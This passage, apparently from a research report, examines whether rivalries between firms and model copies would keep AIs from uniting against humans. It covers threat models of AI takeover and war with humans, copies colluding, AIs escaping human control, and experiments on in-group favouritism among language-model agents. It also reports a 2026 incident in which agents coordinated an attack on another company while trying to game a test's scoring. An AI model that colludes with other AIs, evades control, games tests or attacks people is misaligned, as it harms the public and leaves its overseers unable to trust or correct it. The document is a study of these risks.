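The dispute over control is also hard to break into smaller ones. Goldstein argues that agreeing to an off-switch would itself shift power, because the AI would be weaker in every later negotiation. He compares such bargains to the contest over the Golan Heights in 1967, where whoever held the high ground would have had the advantage in the next war. A right to limited self-improvement would shift power toward the AI, because each improvement would make it somewhat stronger. Humans and AIs could settle thousands of contract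 claims without getting closer to agreement on off-switches or self-improvement.

### Whether AIs would need human allies

Shifting alliances restrain AIs only if the AIs expect to need human help in later disputes. Many probably would expect this while firms and states compete. An AI that works for one firm would need that firm's engineers, customers and lawyers against a rival firm, and they would need the AI.

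Salib and Goldstein argue that AIs could still gain from trading with people even if they did every job better, because humans could keep a comparative advantage. Suppose that an hour of an AI's time produces research worth $1,000 or server maintenance worth $100, and that a human can do only $20 worth of maintenance in an hour. Five humans can replace the AI on maintenance and free it for an hour of research. The AI gains by hiring them for anything less than $200 each, although it is five times as productive as each of them at maintenance. Salib and Goldstein concede that the argument fails if keeping people alive uses energy that AIs could put to better use, and that an AI with no real limits on its time and resources would have no reason to trade.

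Coser's mechanism fails much earlier, when one side thinks it can win permanently. Goldstein expects AI capabilities to grow quickly and sometimes in jumps, so the balance of power may shift too quickly for a bargain to last. Suppose again that war destroys 20 per cent of all resources, and that humans have a 50 per cent chance of winning this year but only a 10 per cent chance next year. Fighting now is worth 40 per cent of the total to humans. Next year AIs could expect 72 per cent from fighting, so they would reject any deal that left humans more than 28 per cent. Unless AIs can commit now to leaving humans at least 40 per cent, humans do better by attacking first, even though no one has harmed them yet.

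That calculation assumes that all humans are on one side and all AIs on the other, a division that cross-cutting ties should prevent. If one firm's AIs suddenly improve and stay loyal to it, its humans gain too, and the humans and AIs of the rival firm have the most reason to worry. The danger of a human–AI war therefore depends on whether people see the new capabilities as belonging to a firm or to AIs in general. Goldstein notes that slow, continuous shifts in power may leave room for bargaining, which would also give firms and states more time to adjust.

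Groups that need each other don't necessarily treat each other decently. In Godazgar and colleagues' bargaining game, players usually included supposed AIs in their deals but gave them less.

### Go-betweens with a say

Relatives of European monarchs could help prevent wars because the monarchs had a say in starting them. To restrain conflict with humans, AIs in firms and governments would also need some influence over decisions. An AI that drafts a board's briefing papers can shape what the board believes, but it can't block the firm's decisions, and the firm can replace it if its advice is unwelcome. Giving AIs more authority, such as a vote on whether to shut down other AIs, would increase their influence but also give an AI that wanted to harm humans more ways to do it. Few of the ties between humans in earlier cases involved such a direct trade-off.

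Human colleagues might be safer go-betweens, since people who rely on an AI every day have a reason to object if their employer treats AIs as enemies. But they might not speak up, because many of the Americans Mutz studied who had friends on both sides preferred to stay out of politics.

A go-between also has to be safe from its own side. In Croatia, an extremist shot a police chief who was negotiating ceasefires. An owner who suspected an AI of sympathy for the other side could retrain it without breaking any law.

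Goldstein is concerned that AI capabilities are hard to measure, because war is more likely when each side misjudges its chance of winning. An AI inside a firm or state could help if both sides trusted it to report what other AIs can do, much as royal daughters abroad sent news home. But humans would need to check whether it was telling the truth, and they largely lack a way to do so. There might also be little time to restrain a conflict. The leopard-skin chief waited some weeks for tempers to cool, whereas Goldstein expects AIs to make military decisions very quickly and to force humans to do the same.

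### Copies on both sides

Rival firms often buy from the same supplier, so they may employ copies of one model. In a dispute between the firms, the shared model is a cross-cutting tie, and the copies might settle easily because each can predict what the other will accept. In a dispute between humans and AIs, the same tie links the AIs in one firm to those in the other.

The strength of these links depends on which models each firm buys. If two firms have 40 AIs each, there are 1,600 ways to pair an AI from one firm with an AI from the other. All 1,600 pairs are copies of each other if both firms use the same model, 800 are if each firm divides its AIs equally between the same two models, and none are if the firms use different models. Using different models should make it harder for AIs to unite against humans, but it also sharpens the division between the firms, because AIs with different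 employers are then also different models.

Loyalty among AIs could be nested, as it is in a segmentary lineage. Copies of a model would unite against a different model from the same developer, all of that developer's models against another developer's, and all AIs against humans. Working for different firms would prevent that last alliance only if an AI's loyalty to its employer outweighed its loyalty to other AIs.

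Identical copies of an AI model are not necessarily loyal to each other. If each copy's goal is to have as much computing power as possible for itself, the copies have reason to compete for it. They have no reason to compete if their goal is a particular state of the world, such as a certain theorem being proved or a certain firm going bankrupt, because they all share that goal. Researchers don't yet know how to reliably choose which kind of goal a model ends up with.

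Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the property and contract rights they propose for AIs might no longer give AIs a reason to keep the peace if they could easily coordinate with many copies of themselves. Goldstein recommends building many AIs that think in different ways. He borrows an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a man with six bullets can hold off a mob of twenty if its members can't coordinate. Regulators might have to ensure this variety, since firms that want the best model will often choose the same one as their rivals.

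### Whether AIs would form one camp

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that AIs should worry us more than other newcomers to society. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), he described fear of AIs as a case of "othering", in which people treat a group as dangerously different and unite against it. He expects firms to build AIs to fit roles humans now fill, and therefore expects AIs to think and act roughly as we do and face the same legal and social pressures.

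People who share this view also deny that AIs are a natural group. The cleverest tenth of humanity could perhaps defeat everyone else if they combined, but they have never seen themselves as a side, and their interests and loyalties lie elsewhere. On this view, an AI looking for allies has no special reason to choose other AIs over humans. An AI from one company would also find it hard to verify the intentions of an AI from another, while each company can inspect its own AIs as closely as it likes. This is probably the best argument that Coser's thesis would apply to AIs, because it explains why divisions between firms could matter more to them than the division between AIs and humans.

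Ajeya Cotra, Holden Karnofsky and Joe Carlsmith, who have all written at length about AI takeover, are more worried. In a scenario Cotra published in 2022, a company trains one capable model with rewards from human judges and puts many copies to work. The copies learn that humans control the rewards and can shut them down. Each could better achieve its goals if humans lost that control, so the copies have the same reason to act and can coordinate easily, even if they feel no solidarity.

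Karnofsky stresses how many AIs there could be. He estimated that the computing power used to train the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. He has also described having AIs check each other as one of the main hopes for safety, though this depends on their not colluding. In a reply to Hanson, Carlsmith argues that Hanson too readily assumes that laws and social pressures would keep protecting humans if AIs held most of the hard power.

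Both sides can accept that an AI in a firm has an employer, a developer, a set of tasks and an owner who can switch it off. Much of their disagreement is about what will matter most. Hanson's side expects it to be the differences between AIs, while Cotra's expects it to be their common position under human control. Current AIs are weak evidence for either view, because the answer may change once AIs have a realistic chance of escaping human control.

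Humans could also undermine any such restraint by treating AIs as a single enemy. Goldstein thinks leaders may blame AIs for lost jobs and find it politically convenient to start a war on them. Yugoslavia's leaders did something similar with nationality. If this happened to AIs, even one that had been loyal to its firm would share a danger with every other AI. Hanson's complaint about othering is therefore a practical warning, whether or not he is right that AIs will be much like us.

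A reader of *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the online post that introduces Goldstein's paper, objected that neither humans nor AIs seemed likely to form a unified party. Goldstein replied that his paper discusses the problem without resolving it, and that a war requires only that one AI, or several acting together, have enough power. This reply is strong, since a small armed force was enough to seize Prijedor. If a single model with many copies could do something similar, the loyalty of all other AIs would not prevent a war from starting, though it could help decide who won.

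Rivalry between firms and states may also make it harder for humans to defend themselves. Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, modeled groups that face a common threat and gain by uniting against it, while the threat gains by keeping them apart. They were writing about infighting between people who worry about AI's current harms and people who worry about its future ones, but the point also applies to firms and states that each depend on their own AIs. The cross-cutting conflicts that keep AIs from uniting against humans would also keep humans from uniting, which would weaken their defense if some AIs attacked anyway.

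### How today's models treat humans and each other

The preprint *AI-AI Bias* (2024), by Walter Laurito and co-authors, tested whether language models favour text written by other models. The models chose between human-written and AI-written versions of texts about products and academic papers, and mostly chose the versions by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The preprint also reports how often humans chose the AI-written version, which helps to separate bias from quality. If models act as buyers or reviewers, such a preference could put people at a disadvantage. But a model could prefer a certain style of writing without any loyalty to other AIs. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are also several generations old. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) found no uniform preference for either algorithmic agents or human experts.

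*When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested group loyalty more directly. The researchers split 64 AI agents into two groups and had each agent divide points between two others by choosing one of 13 options, where more points for one recipient meant fewer for the other. When both groups were AIs, the agents favoured their own group. When told that the other group was entirely human, they showed no such favouritism and chose options near the middle.

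The agents treated human outsiders better than AI outsiders, which is encouraging. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a norm about humans that models learn in training and apply only when they believe they are dealing with a human. The favouritism could return when the agents were unsure whether the others were human. An AI that negotiates with another firm by email will often be unsure, so this restraint may fail in ordinary work.

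The agents in that experiment gave up nothing when they made their allocations, and this seems to matter a great deal. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, put AI agents in small societies, usually of eight, with two arbitrarily named groups. The agents spent ten rounds dividing points between a member of their own group and a member of the other. Chen then tested single decisions by 15 OpenAI models and three of Anthropic's Claude models. Among the models that responded to a group label alone, agents that could not keep any points typically gave about 6 more points out of 10 to their own side. When they could keep points for themselves, the gap fell to about 2.

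The behaviour agents had seen from other members mattered more. With points at stake, ten rounds of experience increased favouritism by about 3.5 to 8 points in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. Chen then replaced the real history with scripted ones. Favouritism nearly vanished when everyone in the script shared equally, and it reversed in all 15 models when the agent's own group had favoured the other group. In the 11 stronger models, how individuals had treated them could also outweigh group membership. These models gave more to an outsider who had been generous to them than to the available member of their own group who had been stingy.

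On this evidence, AIs behave more like newcomers who copy local custom than like people with deep loyalties. AIs that saw humans and AIs in the same firm help each other might learn to favour their firm over AIs as a group. If they saw people routinely give AIs the worst terms, they might instead learn to treat the division between humans and AIs as the one that matters. Chen's societies contained no humans, so both possibilities are extrapolations.

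Some newer models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, split points almost equally when they built up their own history. Given a scripted history in which each group favoured itself, Astra and Sonnet favoured their own side by more than 5 points. Opus did so by less than 1, though it did copy a history of generosity towards the other group. A developer may therefore be able to build a model that resists taking sides, but Chen's results don't show what made Opus different.

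Two of Chen's other tests are relevant to employment. In one, two members of an agent's own group repeatedly mistreated it while the rest went along. In 14 of the 15 OpenAI models, 92 to 100 per cent of agents gave up 3 of their 10 points to leave when another group was available. A public reprimand by the rest of the group restored the victims' attachment better than an apology did. In the other test, agents that had moved to a new group favoured strangers with the new label over strangers with the old one, again in 14 of the 15 models. Most people who change jobs keep some feeling for their former colleagues, but only some of the models went on rewarding old partners who had treated them well. If an AI's loyalty follows its current label, moving it between firms won't necessarily create a lasting tie between the firms.

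*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, METR, 2026) examined a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents coordinated a several-day attack on another company, Hugging Face. The incident shows that AIs can organize themselves without their developer's permission. But the paper explains that the agents were mainly trying to trick a test's scoring system, so the incident reveals little about whether they would side with an employer against a rival or with other AIs against people.

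None of these experiments separates loyalty to an employer from loyalty to one's own kind, as Fraune did when she gave people robot teammates and human opponents. A direct test of the thesis would put both humans and AIs on each of two teams, let each AI keep the points it didn't give away, and compare how many it gave to a human teammate and to an AI opponent. Researchers could then use copies of one model on both teams, or threaten the AIs with replacement, and see whether the AIs stayed loyal to their teammates.
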